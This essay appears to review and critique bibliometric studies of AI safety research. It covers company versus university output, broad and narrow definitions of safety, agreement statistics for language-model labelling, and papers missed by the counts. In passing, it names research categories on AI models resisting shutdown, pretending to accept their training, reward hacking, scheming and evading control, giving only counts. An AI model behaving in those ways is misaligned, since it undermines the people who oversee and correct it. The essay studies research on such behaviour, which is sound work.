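The companies lag well behind the universities in medicine and misinformation. But they devote about twice the share of their papers to accuracy, and the two groups devote nearly equal shares to behaviour, disclosure and copyright. These numbers are stronger evidence that both groups published little on these subjects than that companies in particular avoided them.

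The percentages are probably too low for both groups. The search for medical papers used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients or diagnosis. But some matches had little to do with risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to the influence of people who worry about AI causing human extinction. They argue that a company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. Delaney and colleagues reason similarly about model organisms, which mostly interest the people whose influence Strauss and colleagues criticise. If companies avoid whatever makes their products look dangerous, that would hold back research on both today's harms and future catastrophes.

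Access to data may matter as much as incentives. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, while academics have to rely on press reports or the few public chat logs. This could explain why universities also publish so little on behaviour. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers protected access to these records.

### Has Anthropic turned away from safety?

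In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) estimated the share of safety research in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. Finke found that the share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

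Finke used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety research if the probability for safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the share of safety research changed over time.

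Titles are a poor guide to content. The title "Melting Pot 2.0" doesn't indicate that the paper is about cooperation between AI agents, so a model that sees only the title may misclassify it. Such errors could create a false trend if a company changed how it names its papers. The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, and the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

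The choice of sources probably caused a bigger problem. One reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. If researchers moved their safety work to that blog over time, the safety share on the main site would fall even if they were writing more. Finke agreed to include the blog in a new version.

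The Future of Life Institute's figures show the same trend, with Anthropic's research on extreme risks rising from seven items in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Both findings could be correct, because a company's safety output can grow while its other publications grow faster. Finke suggests a similar explanation, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal.

Comparing shares between companies is even harder. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. One commenter argued that the important figure is safety's share of all work on the most advanced language models, and that it can't be calculated from public data because companies publish so little of that work. Finke described the study as an "accurate measurement" of something with a doubtful connection to the real question, though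 "accurate" seems too strong given the missing blog.

### Who gets the credit for a paper?

Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, more than the other AI companies, OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). The Tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 conference papers for safety organisations and funders, then had a language model check each match. They also ranked organisations by the number of papers on which each was the main organisation. MATS comes first in that ranking with 48, followed by the Quebec AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

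The first ranking favours MATS and Mila. A company counts as the main organisation only if its own authors lead the paper, while a training programme can get that credit from a mention in the acknowledgements. The creators also say their classifier over-credited Mila, sometimes naming it the main organisation because a member had co-written or mentored a paper, but not doing the same for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

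Suppose a MATS trainee did most of the work on a paper, and the co-authors are two university researchers and a mentor from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's credit would range from nothing to a whole paper, depending on how papers are counted.

| Count | Rule | Google DeepMind's credit |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Any author from the organisation | 1 |
| Tracker, any affiliation | Any author from the organisation | 1 |
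| Strauss and colleagues | Organisation's share of the authors | ¼ |
| Delaney and colleagues | First author, or paper on the company's website | 0, or 1 if it is on the website |
| Future of Life Institute | Case by case, mostly ignoring collaborations | Probably 0 |
| Tracker, main organisation | Organisation that led the work | 0 |

Splitting credit also makes companies look more productive relative to universities. Before Strauss and colleagues split credit, their dataset had 795 safety papers from universities and 383 from companies. Afterwards it had the equivalent of 438 and 255, a drop of 45% for universities and 33% for companies.

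Even under the most generous counting rule, the leading companies account for only a small part of conference research on safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of those searched, and that total assumes no paper had authors from two of them. Their contribution to the field is larger, since much of their work appears on their own websites. Ryan Greenblatt, a leading researcher on control, wrote under Stein-Perlman's post that counting papers wasn't a good way to compare companies with outsiders. His impression was that outside research was competitive with the companies' and had probably contributed more to safety overall.

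Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. About 600 papers have a confirmed link to at least one organisation or funder on the Tracker's list, and the Tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations.

Papers with such a link are also a shrinking share of the total, down from five of the nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 from 2026 that the creators could search. Most of the recent growth at these conferences has come from researchers with no visible connection to organisations that specialise in safety.

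## How much does the definition of safety change the counts?

Two teams can find about the same amount of safety research at the same conferences and still disagree about which papers count. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety, while Silva and Oduro used a narrow one. Silva and Oduro compared both teams' labels for 4,317 papers that both had collected. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety research, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% as safety.

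### The same papers under two definitions

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from twelve venues that include nine of Silva and Oduro's ten. The set had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes both specialist terms, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and words that could appear in almost any machine learning paper, such as "testing" and "validation".

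Roytburg and Miller found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others, so they added a second filter. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. Their prompt described safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", which covers a lot of ordinary engineering.

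Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111; one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, uncorrected for chance.

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, venue and year, and found 79% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had taken from venues both studies covered. The table shows their percentages as approximate numbers of papers. Explainability has its own row because Roytburg and Miller label it separately in their data, although they treat it as part of safety.

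| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 514 (27.3%) | 583 (31.0%) | 604 (32.1%) | 181 (9.6%) |
| Explainability | 344 | 66 (19.2%) | 153 (44.5%) | 62 (18.0%) | 63 (18.3%) |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 98 (4.7%) | 94 (4.5%) | 201 (9.6%) | 1,696 (81.1%) |

Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition add the reliability class to safety. This raises the overlap in the first row from 514 papers to 1,097, or 58%. The other 785 would still be missing, so reliability explains only part of the disagreement.

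The overlap is also smaller than 27% if only Silva and Oduro's final safety papers count. The comparison uses the classes from their first stage, and their second stage dropped nearly a third of the safety candidates. If it dropped the same proportion of the overlapping papers, about 350 of the 1,882 papers would be left, or 19%.

The totals don't show any of this. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers with safety keywords and no ethics keywords, or 2.8% of their collection. Silva and Oduro's safety papers make up 3.1% of theirs. Someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that the definition hardly matters.

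The totals are close partly because Roytburg and Miller combined a broad definition with a restrictive search. The model classified only papers that contained one of their keywords, and their list probably missed many safety papers. Silva and Oduro's first stage produced roughly 1,500 safety candidates from 2020 to 2024, but the matched papers include only about 680 of their candidates across all years. Some of the rest may be among the papers that Silva and Oduro failed to match. The 91% success rate in the keyword test is weak evidence that the list was thorough, because the safety papers in that test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

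Agreement on ethics labels is much higher, at 81%. Both teams define ethics mainly by harm to people, through discrimination, loss of privacy or decisions nobody is accountable for. Ethics papers also use more distinctive vocabulary. A paper that mentions "disparate impact" is very likely about fairness, whereas "robust" can describe almost any method that works well.

Part of the agreement about ethics also comes from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, that publish little else. They supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers, and Silva and Oduro's model placed over 95% of the matched papers from each in either ethics or safety, compared with 37% for NeurIPS.

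### The borderline subjects

Most of the disagreement comes from a few subjects that researchers could reasonably classify in more than one way. The table adds the definition used by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which is even broader. Where a definition doesn't mention a subject, the entry is an inference from the definition's general wording.

| Subject | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
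|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on image classifiers | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| Explaining a model's decisions | Safety | Safety | Safety, reliability or ethics, depending on the purpose |
| Social bias in language models | Safety | Ethics | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |
| Training methods that protect privacy | Mostly not safety | Ethics | Ethics |
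| Reinforcement learning within safety limits | Probably safety | Often safety | Often general machine learning |

Research on the robustness of image models probably accounts for many of the 583 papers that moved from safety to reliability. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that older research agendas would have counted this work as safety. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Much of the research on the last two falls outside the narrow definition.

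Explainability papers split the most evenly across the four classes. Of the 344 papers with that label, Silva and Oduro's model put 45% in reliability and 18–19% in each of the other three classes. A method that shows which pixels led a model to diagnose a tumour could count as reliability, or as ethics if its purpose is to let patients challenge the diagnosis.

Whether bias research counts as safety makes the largest measurable difference. Silva and Oduro's ethics class includes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, but ETO treats unwanted bias as a safety problem. Moving these papers into safety would raise Silva and Oduro's count from 2,182 to 3,960, an increase of 81%. Some of them, such as purely theoretical arguments about fairness, would not meet ETO's definition, so the actual increase under that definition would be somewhat smaller.

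Privacy is another large subject, with 949 papers, more than Silva and Oduro found on interpretability. Counting privacy as safety would raise their safety count by 43%. Their count already includes work on extracting personal data from language models.

Safe reinforcement learning complicates the counts largely because of its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and "safe" often means that it stays within a set limit while it learns, such as a maximum force for a robot arm. Silva and Oduro explain the 604 papers in general machine learning by saying that they use safety words in a different sense. Their example is "conservative" reinforcement learning, which usually means keeping a system close to behaviour already seen in its data.

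That plausibly explains some of the 604, but they are the largest group in the row, and one example can't explain them all. Others may be errors by one of the language models. The keyword list included general terms, so Gemini had to judge many ordinary papers, and it could have accepted some that are not safety research under either definition.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work apart?

Counts that compare safety with ethics assume that the two are separate fields. Roytburg and Miller tested this by linking coauthors. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564, and scored each remaining author by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field.

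Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the fields as links between people who work exclusively on safety and people who work exclusively on ethics, which can't be right. By their definition, a purely safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a purely ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword, so the two could not have a paper in common. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the 4,564, to one side or the other.

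The method also makes the separation look greater than it is. When two people write a paper together, its keywords are added to both their scores, which pushes them towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller found that the real network was far more divided than networks with randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling removes the built-in connection between co-authors' labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83% is due to that connection.

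Their figures for indirect links suggest a less complete divide. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Within that distance, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics.

The content of the papers gives stronger evidence of a divide. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full text of 3,536 safety and ethics papers and score how far each one addressed the other field's positions. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

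Safety and ethics research overlap much more in their subjects than in their debates. One of the researchers also labelled every paper using a combined list of safety and ethics categories. The ethics part of the list supplied 28% of the labels for disengaged safety papers, and the safety part supplied 17% of those for disengaged ethics papers. Many authors evidently work on problems that also belong to the other field but don't discuss that field, and a small change in definition can move their papers from one count to the other.

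### Why 2% and 6% can both be right

ETO's broad definition gives a safety share of 2% to 3% of all AI research, while Silva and Oduro's narrow one gives 6.4% of conference papers in 2025. This looks backwards, since a narrower definition should produce a smaller share.

One reason is the choice of years, since the 6.4% covers a single year at the end of very fast growth. Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers among the 23,881 that the conferences they studied accepted from 2020 to 2022, or 0.7%. ETO's figure for 2017–2022 was 2%, about three times as high, so the broad definition did give the larger share in roughly the same period.

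The shares also differ because they use different denominators. ETO divides by all AI research, while Silva and Oduro divide by papers from a few conferences that safety researchers favour. The table shows how much the share changes with the denominator.

| Safety papers | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, 2025: 1,282 | 20,160 conference papers from 2025 | 6.4% |
| Narrow definition, 2020–2025: 2,182 | 69,290 conference papers | 3.1% |
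| The same 2,182 papers | About 1.84 million AI articles, 2019–2024 | 0.1% |
| Narrow definition plus fairness and discrimination: 3,960 | 69,290 conference papers | 5.7% |
| ETO's broad definition, 2019–2024: about 56,000 | About 1.84 million AI articles | 3% |

The 0.1% underestimates narrow safety research's share worldwide because it leaves out narrow safety papers published in journals, at workshops and at other conferences. Even so, the choice of denominator can change the share more than the definition of safety does. Adding fairness and discrimination to the narrow definition nearly doubles the share, while replacing the conference total with ETO's total divides it by more than 25.

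Readers can't compare "only 2% of AI research is about safety" with "6% of papers are about safety" unless they know the years and the denominator behind each figure. The difference doesn't show that safety's share of research has tripled.

### The case for a broad definition

In their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to associating AI safety so closely with the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They argue that this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus sidelines the engineers already repairing today's fragile systems, and that practical lawmakers may dismiss the subject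 as science fiction.

They want people to see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where protecting people has always included preventing ordinary malfunctions. They don't argue that existential risk is unimportant.

Their evidence is the review's 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, which they sorted by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

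1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes models that nobody can interpret
3. systems with badly specified requirements or designs
4. lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a system that resists correction

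The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group. The most common type of work was developing and testing algorithms, such as classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs.

The review shows that many researchers write about safety without mentioning superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what the whole field contains, because its search terms included "robust" and it left out forum posts and most preprints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh limited the search-term problem by screening out papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI.

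Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study partly fixes this by expanding the safety collection to 1,780 papers with work from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all of which have published on the risks of highly capable AI. Each paper could have up to three labels, so the next two tables count labels rather than papers.

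| Main category of risk | Examples | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System misspecification | Poor modelling choices, inflated benchmarks | 795 | 23% |
| Lack of monitoring | Models nobody can interpret, hidden goals | 593 | 17% |
| Changing conditions | Inputs unlike the training data | 470 | 13% |
| Unsafe exploration | Dangerous actions during learning | 394 | 11% |
| Lack of control | Reward hacking, resistance to shutdown | 367 | 10% |
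| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled data, fragile representations | 339 | 10% |
| Adversarial attacks | Altered images, tricking chatbots into breaking their rules | 314 | 9% |
| Risks in particular domains | Robots, cyberattacks, weapons design | 235 | 7% |

| Main category of remedy | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 944 | 25% |
| Monitoring, detection and evaluation | 559 | 15% |
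| Mechanistic interpretability | 526 | 14% |
| Learning goals and preferences from people | 471 | 12% |
| Forecasting and research about research | 393 | 10% |
| Theoretical foundations | 348 | 9% |
| Safe deployment engineering | 290 | 8% |
| Control of behaviour and limits on capabilities | 282 | 7% |

Robustness is the largest area here by a wide margin, but interpretability is the largest in both conference censuses. Which area gets the most attention therefore depends on how safety is defined, even when papers are labelled carefully.

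Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's broad collection still has at least as much material on extreme risks as Silva and Oduro's. It has 120 labels for instrumental goals (aims such as gaining resources that would help a system achieve almost any other goal), 34 for resistance to shutdown, 33 for models that only pretend to accept their training, and 21 for the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. The categories differ and a paper can have several labels, but the gap is probably due mainly to the sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately collected preprints from organisations that specialise in such risks, while Silva and Oduro used only conference papers.

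### The case for a narrow definition

The main argument for a narrow definition is that almost any improvement to an AI system makes it safer in some sense. For example, a more accurate medical classifier harms fewer patients. If that is enough to count as safety research, the total will grow whenever AI improves, and readers will learn little from it about whether anyone is working on misuse or loss of control. Critics call it "safetywashing" to present general progress in AI as progress in safety. Silva and Oduro give reliability its own class partly to avoid this.

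Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection shows that the concern is justified. The most common risk label in their safety papers is "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 uses. For many of their categories, they chose an example paper at random. The example for malicious deepfakes is *Consistency Models*, which introduced a fast way of generating images, and the example for risks from low performance is a paper on helping language models remember very long texts. Both papers are relevant to those risks, but researchers would almost certainly have written them even if they had no interest in safety. Riedel and Deibel excluded such papers from their 2020 database for that reason.

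Silva and Oduro's second reason for choosing the definition that dominates leading AI companies' safety policies is that it determines which risks oblige a company to act. Those policies mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but some are broader. Nvidia's policy includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the policy of Cohere, which develops language models, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

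Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition in their count, but they also criticize it. They argue that it treats a hypothetical catastrophe as a safety problem and documented harm to Black people as mere bias. Silva and Oduro are therefore closer to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh on what safety should mean, even though their own count is much stricter.

Their rules also send most research on social bias to the ethics class. A finding that safety papers rarely discuss race would then be partly a result of those rules, as they acknowledge, so they added measures that don't depend on where they drew the line between safety and ethics. They identified 254 papers focused on race and recorded the vocabulary each abstract used to describe the harm. Only three used the language of safety. They also found that 55% of these papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of the papers in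 the corpus.

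## How reliable are the labels, and what do the collections miss?

Even after researchers fix a definition of safety, they can apply it inconsistently or fail to collect papers that fit it. Silva and Oduro's tests suggest that their labels are reliable enough to rank broad groups of research, but much less reliable for deciding which borderline papers to count. Gaps in the collections probably affect small areas more, since researchers in some of those areas publish mostly in places that the main counts leave out.

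### Agreement beyond chance

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by having a second language model, Gemma 4, relabel samples of their papers with the same prompts. In the second stage, where the model decides whether a candidate paper stays in the study, the two models agreed 85% of the time. But both models kept most candidates, so they would often have agreed even if they had been guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

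kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.61. The two models agreed 85% of the time. If they had guessed at random but kept candidates as often as they did, they would have agreed about 72% of the time, because (0.85 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72. Their agreement was therefore 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28.

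The split of 1,000 candidates below, reconstructed from the summary figures, would produce these results. The real split is probably less symmetrical.

| | Second model keeps | Second model drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's model keeps | 760 | 75 | 835 |
| Study's model drops | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| Total | 835 | 165 | 1,000 |

By chance, the two models would both keep a paper 69.7% of the time (0.835 × 0.835) and both drop it 2.7% of the time (0.165 × 0.165), so they would agree about 72% of the time. In this example, the second model keeps 91% of the papers that the study's model kept, but drops only 55% of the papers that the study's model dropped. The models mostly agree on clear safety papers but often disagree on which papers are too marginal to count.

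Kappa falls sharply when one label is much more common than the other, so Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of papers that the models keep. In the example, that is 2 × 0.835 × 0.165, or 0.28, which gives an AC1 of 0.79, the same as the published figure. As one label becomes more common, Gwet's estimate shrinks while kappa's grows. The higher score doesn't remove the problem with the dropped papers, because both measures summarise the same decisions.

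If the models also disagreed on 15% of the 3,172 safety candidates, whether about 480 papers were counted would depend on the model used, compared with a final count of 2,182. The number of disputed papers could be higher or lower, because the test combined safety candidates with ethics candidates. The study's model dropped 31% of the safety candidates but only 19% of the ethics candidates.

People may not do much better. Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) staff and outside colleagues agreed on 75% of the articles that both had marked. ETO gives no kappa for this test, but it would be roughly 0.42 if about 31% of those articles were about safety, as ETO's accuracy figures imply for its checking set.

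### Agreement about areas

The two models also agreed 85% of the time on which group of research areas a paper belonged to, but here kappa is 0.83 because, with many groups to choose from, they would have agreed by chance only about 12% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the broad divisions are repeatable.

The score is slightly inflated because Silva and Oduro told the second model whether each paper was in the safety class or the ethics class, so it chose from seven groups instead of fourteen. If the second model used each group about as often as the study's model did, correcting for this would lower kappa to around 0.80.

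A bigger limitation is that the test measures agreement on groups of areas, not individual areas. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same group, so confusing one with the other would not count as a disagreement. Another group contains eight areas, including safeguards, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biorisk. The two models could disagree about every paper on scheming or control and still get a perfect score, as long as both put those papers somewhere in that group. The test therefore supports the finding that research on understanding models outweighs research on oversight, but it doesn't support the exact counts for the smallest areas, such as 14 papers on scheming and two on control.

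### When both models are wrong

One of the researchers read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed about a label important to the findings. The researcher made 131 decisions on 124 papers, and 96 of those decisions (73%) matched the study's label. More than half of the decisions were about other matters, such as whether a paper mentioned harm to people.

| Disputed label | Decisions | Matched the study's label |
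|---|---|---|
| First stage: safety or ethics candidate, or neither | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Second stage: keep or drop the candidate | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Three labels about race | 35 | 30 (86%) |
| All | 131 | 96 (73%) |

The first stage did worst. In all 18 of its errors, the study's model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. Silva and Oduro had designed the first stage to err this way. The second stage's good result is reassuring, but there was only one reviewer, who used the same definitions as the prompt. The review did not cover the research-area labels.

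It also left out every paper on which the models agreed, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. Two models can easily make the same mistake when they follow the same instructions and read the same abstract. The second-stage results imply that the study's label was wrong in about 22 disputed cases per 1,000 candidates. If both models were wrong on 5% of the 850 papers they agreed about, that would add another 42 or 43 errors, nearly twice the number from disputed cases. To find out how often the models share a mistake, a person would have to check a random sample that included undisputed papers.

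The reviewer also could not catch errors that come from reading only titles and abstracts. An author might mention safety in the abstract to attract readers and then hardly discuss it, or leave the practical use of an interpretability method for the last section. Such errors especially affect the second stage, which depends on how central safety is to a paper, and may help explain its low kappa. ETO's classifier can label an article from even less, its English title alone. Of all the articles in ETO's corpus, 51% have no abstract, though the share may be lower for AI research.

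### Nineteen missing company papers

Even with accurate labels, a count will be too low if the collection misses relevant papers. Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. After they fixed an error in their code, the total rose to 80, so the first version had missed nearly a quarter of the papers.

| Approach | First version | Corrected version | Papers added |
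|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) | 10 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) | 2 |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) | 2 |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) | 2 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (5%) | 3 (4%) | 0 |
| Honest AI | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) | 1 |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| Unlearning | 0 (0%) | 2 (3%) | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
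| Multi-agent safety | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Control | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |

The correction did not change the main conclusions. Human feedback and interpretability together made up 62% of the papers in the first version and 63% in the corrected one. In both versions, Delaney and colleagues named multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design as likely to progress slowly without outside help. But the lead of human feedback over interpretability grew from four papers to 12, and the corrected version had at least one company paper on unlearning, where the first had none. A funder using the first version to find subjects that companies ignored would have been wrong about unlearning.

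In September 2025, a year after the study came out, the institute's summary page by Delaney and colleagues still gave the uncorrected total of 61.

The corrected list still lacks seven interpretability papers and posts from Google DeepMind that Arthur Conmy listed. Adding them would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30%, above its share in the faulty first version. In the comments under *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney decided against adding them because including work from one company later would have made the comparison between companies inconsistent. That rule is reasonable for comparing companies, but it leaves interpretability undercounted.

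### Work published elsewhere

Silva and Oduro counted only conference papers, which excludes workshop papers, preprints and company reports. They also left out demonstrations, tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and the "Findings" volumes, in which language-processing conferences publish additional papers that don't make the main programme. Leaving out the dataset and benchmark tracks probably reduces the count for evaluations more than for other areas, since researchers often publish a new safety test as a benchmark. The census has 91 papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness and 11 on dangerous capabilities, and both numbers would probably be higher with those tracks included.

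Dangerous-capability evaluations are also undercounted because AI companies report many of them in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Conference censuses don't cover system cards, and Delaney and colleagues likewise excluded research that companies published in forms other than papers. Neither study measured how much evaluation work this left out, but 11 conference papers in six years is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

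Leaving out forum posts mainly affects the count of theoretical work. Agent foundations accounts for 1.7% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, while foundational work made up 31% of Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 collection, which came mostly from the Alignment Forum. Part of the gap exists because other areas have grown since then, and the two categories are not identical.

Reviews that include posts can still miss very new ideas. Arb Research used the Alignment Forum for its 2025 review and tried to include early work that was hard to follow, but found that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning subjects on which people could already write a paper. Even the broadest review will miss research that exists only as a vague proposal or a private discussion.

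Following citations has a similar effect. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to read the 3,000 or so that the model was confident were about safety. As a result, it underrepresents blog posts and work outside arXiv. It could also miss almost all the work of a group of researchers who rarely cite the original 350 papers, even if they publish on arXiv.

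Chinese is the largest known language gap in worldwide counts. According to ETO, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and earlier versions of its corpus had better coverage. ETO gives only a single total for safety, so readers can't tell from it which areas are affected. If the missing articles follow the pattern that Toner and Acharya found in China's English-language work, robustness is undercounted more than interpretability. That is a guess from older data, and Chinese researchers may choose different subjects when they write in Chinese.

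### Research that companies keep private

Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially likely to withhold research on robustness, because a paper on defending a model can also help people attack it. Interpretability research is safer to publish. If they are right, published papers make interpretability look larger relative to robustness than it is inside the companies.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish. Methods that make a model more honest or better at using human feedback can make it a better product, so publishing them could help competitors. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend time turning a result into a paper.

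Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research is missing for these reasons. ETO has the same problem with commercial and military research in general, and says it can't tell how different its data would look with this work included. Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives can suggest where unpublished work is likely, but not how much of it there is.

### Recent papers

Because safety research has grown so quickly, a count that is a year out of date can miss a real shift in the balance between areas, even if every label is right. Interpretability and monitoring make up 36% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection for 2020–2025. If the collection had stopped at the end of 2024, the share would have been about 40%, because other areas grew faster in 2025.

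Large databases take time to add new publications and their details. The Emerging Technology Observatory advises caution with data from the past one or two years on its Map of Science, the public version of CSET's citation clusters.

The delay is longer for the clusters themselves. When the Emerging Technology Observatory redraws them, an article can influence the boundaries only if it meets one of two conditions:

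- It is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one other article and has been cited at least once.
- It is more than four years old and cites at least ten other articles.

The software then adds every other article to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. The boundaries were last redrawn in December 2025, so articles published after about March 2023 had no influence on them. Because 85% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers are from 2024 and 2025, most of these papers sit in clusters defined by older work.

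This puts new areas at a serious disadvantage. *AI Control*, the paper that set out the control agenda, appeared in December 2023, too late to help form a cluster. Later papers on control, however many there were, had to go into clusters built around other subjects. They may form their own cluster when the clusters are next redrawn, and the area could then seem to appear suddenly, years after researchers began working on it.

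### What a count should disclose

Publishing the underlying data makes errors easier to find. Delaney and colleagues put their list of papers online, which let a Google DeepMind researcher notice how much of one team's work was missing. Another commenter on the forum post asked for a flowchart, common in literature reviews, showing how they had collected and filtered the papers. Silva and Oduro plan to release their prompts, code and labels once a venue accepts their paper. ETO releases many of its safety labels but can't publish its full corpus because of licences.

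To let others check a count, its creators should disclose:

- every source and conference track they searched, the languages covered, and the date of the search
- the number of papers that each step added or removed
- the full definitions, rules for borderline cases and prompts, with the exact version of any model
- a list of all the papers considered, including rejected ones, with the label for each
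- how often labellers agreed on each area, and how often they used each label, so that readers can calculate kappa themselves
- the results of a human check on a random sample that includes papers on which the models agreed
- a dated record of corrections, with the old and new totals for each area

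## Does a low paper count show that an area is neglected?

A low paper count does not show on its own that an area is neglected. An area is neglected if it gets less effort than its importance and tractability warrant, and a paper count at best measures only effort. Among the areas that researchers have called neglected, multi-agent safety has the strongest evidence for the label. It is small in several counts, and the experts who rated it think more work on it would be worthwhile. Most of the other claims of neglect depend heavily on where someone looked for papers or how they defined safety.

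### From few papers to neglect

A low paper count shows that an area is neglected only if the number of papers reflects the effort going into it, the area is important, and more work is likely to help. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of company papers can't identify funding opportunities by itself, because a funder also needs to know how promising the research is, whether it could do harm, and who is best placed to support it.

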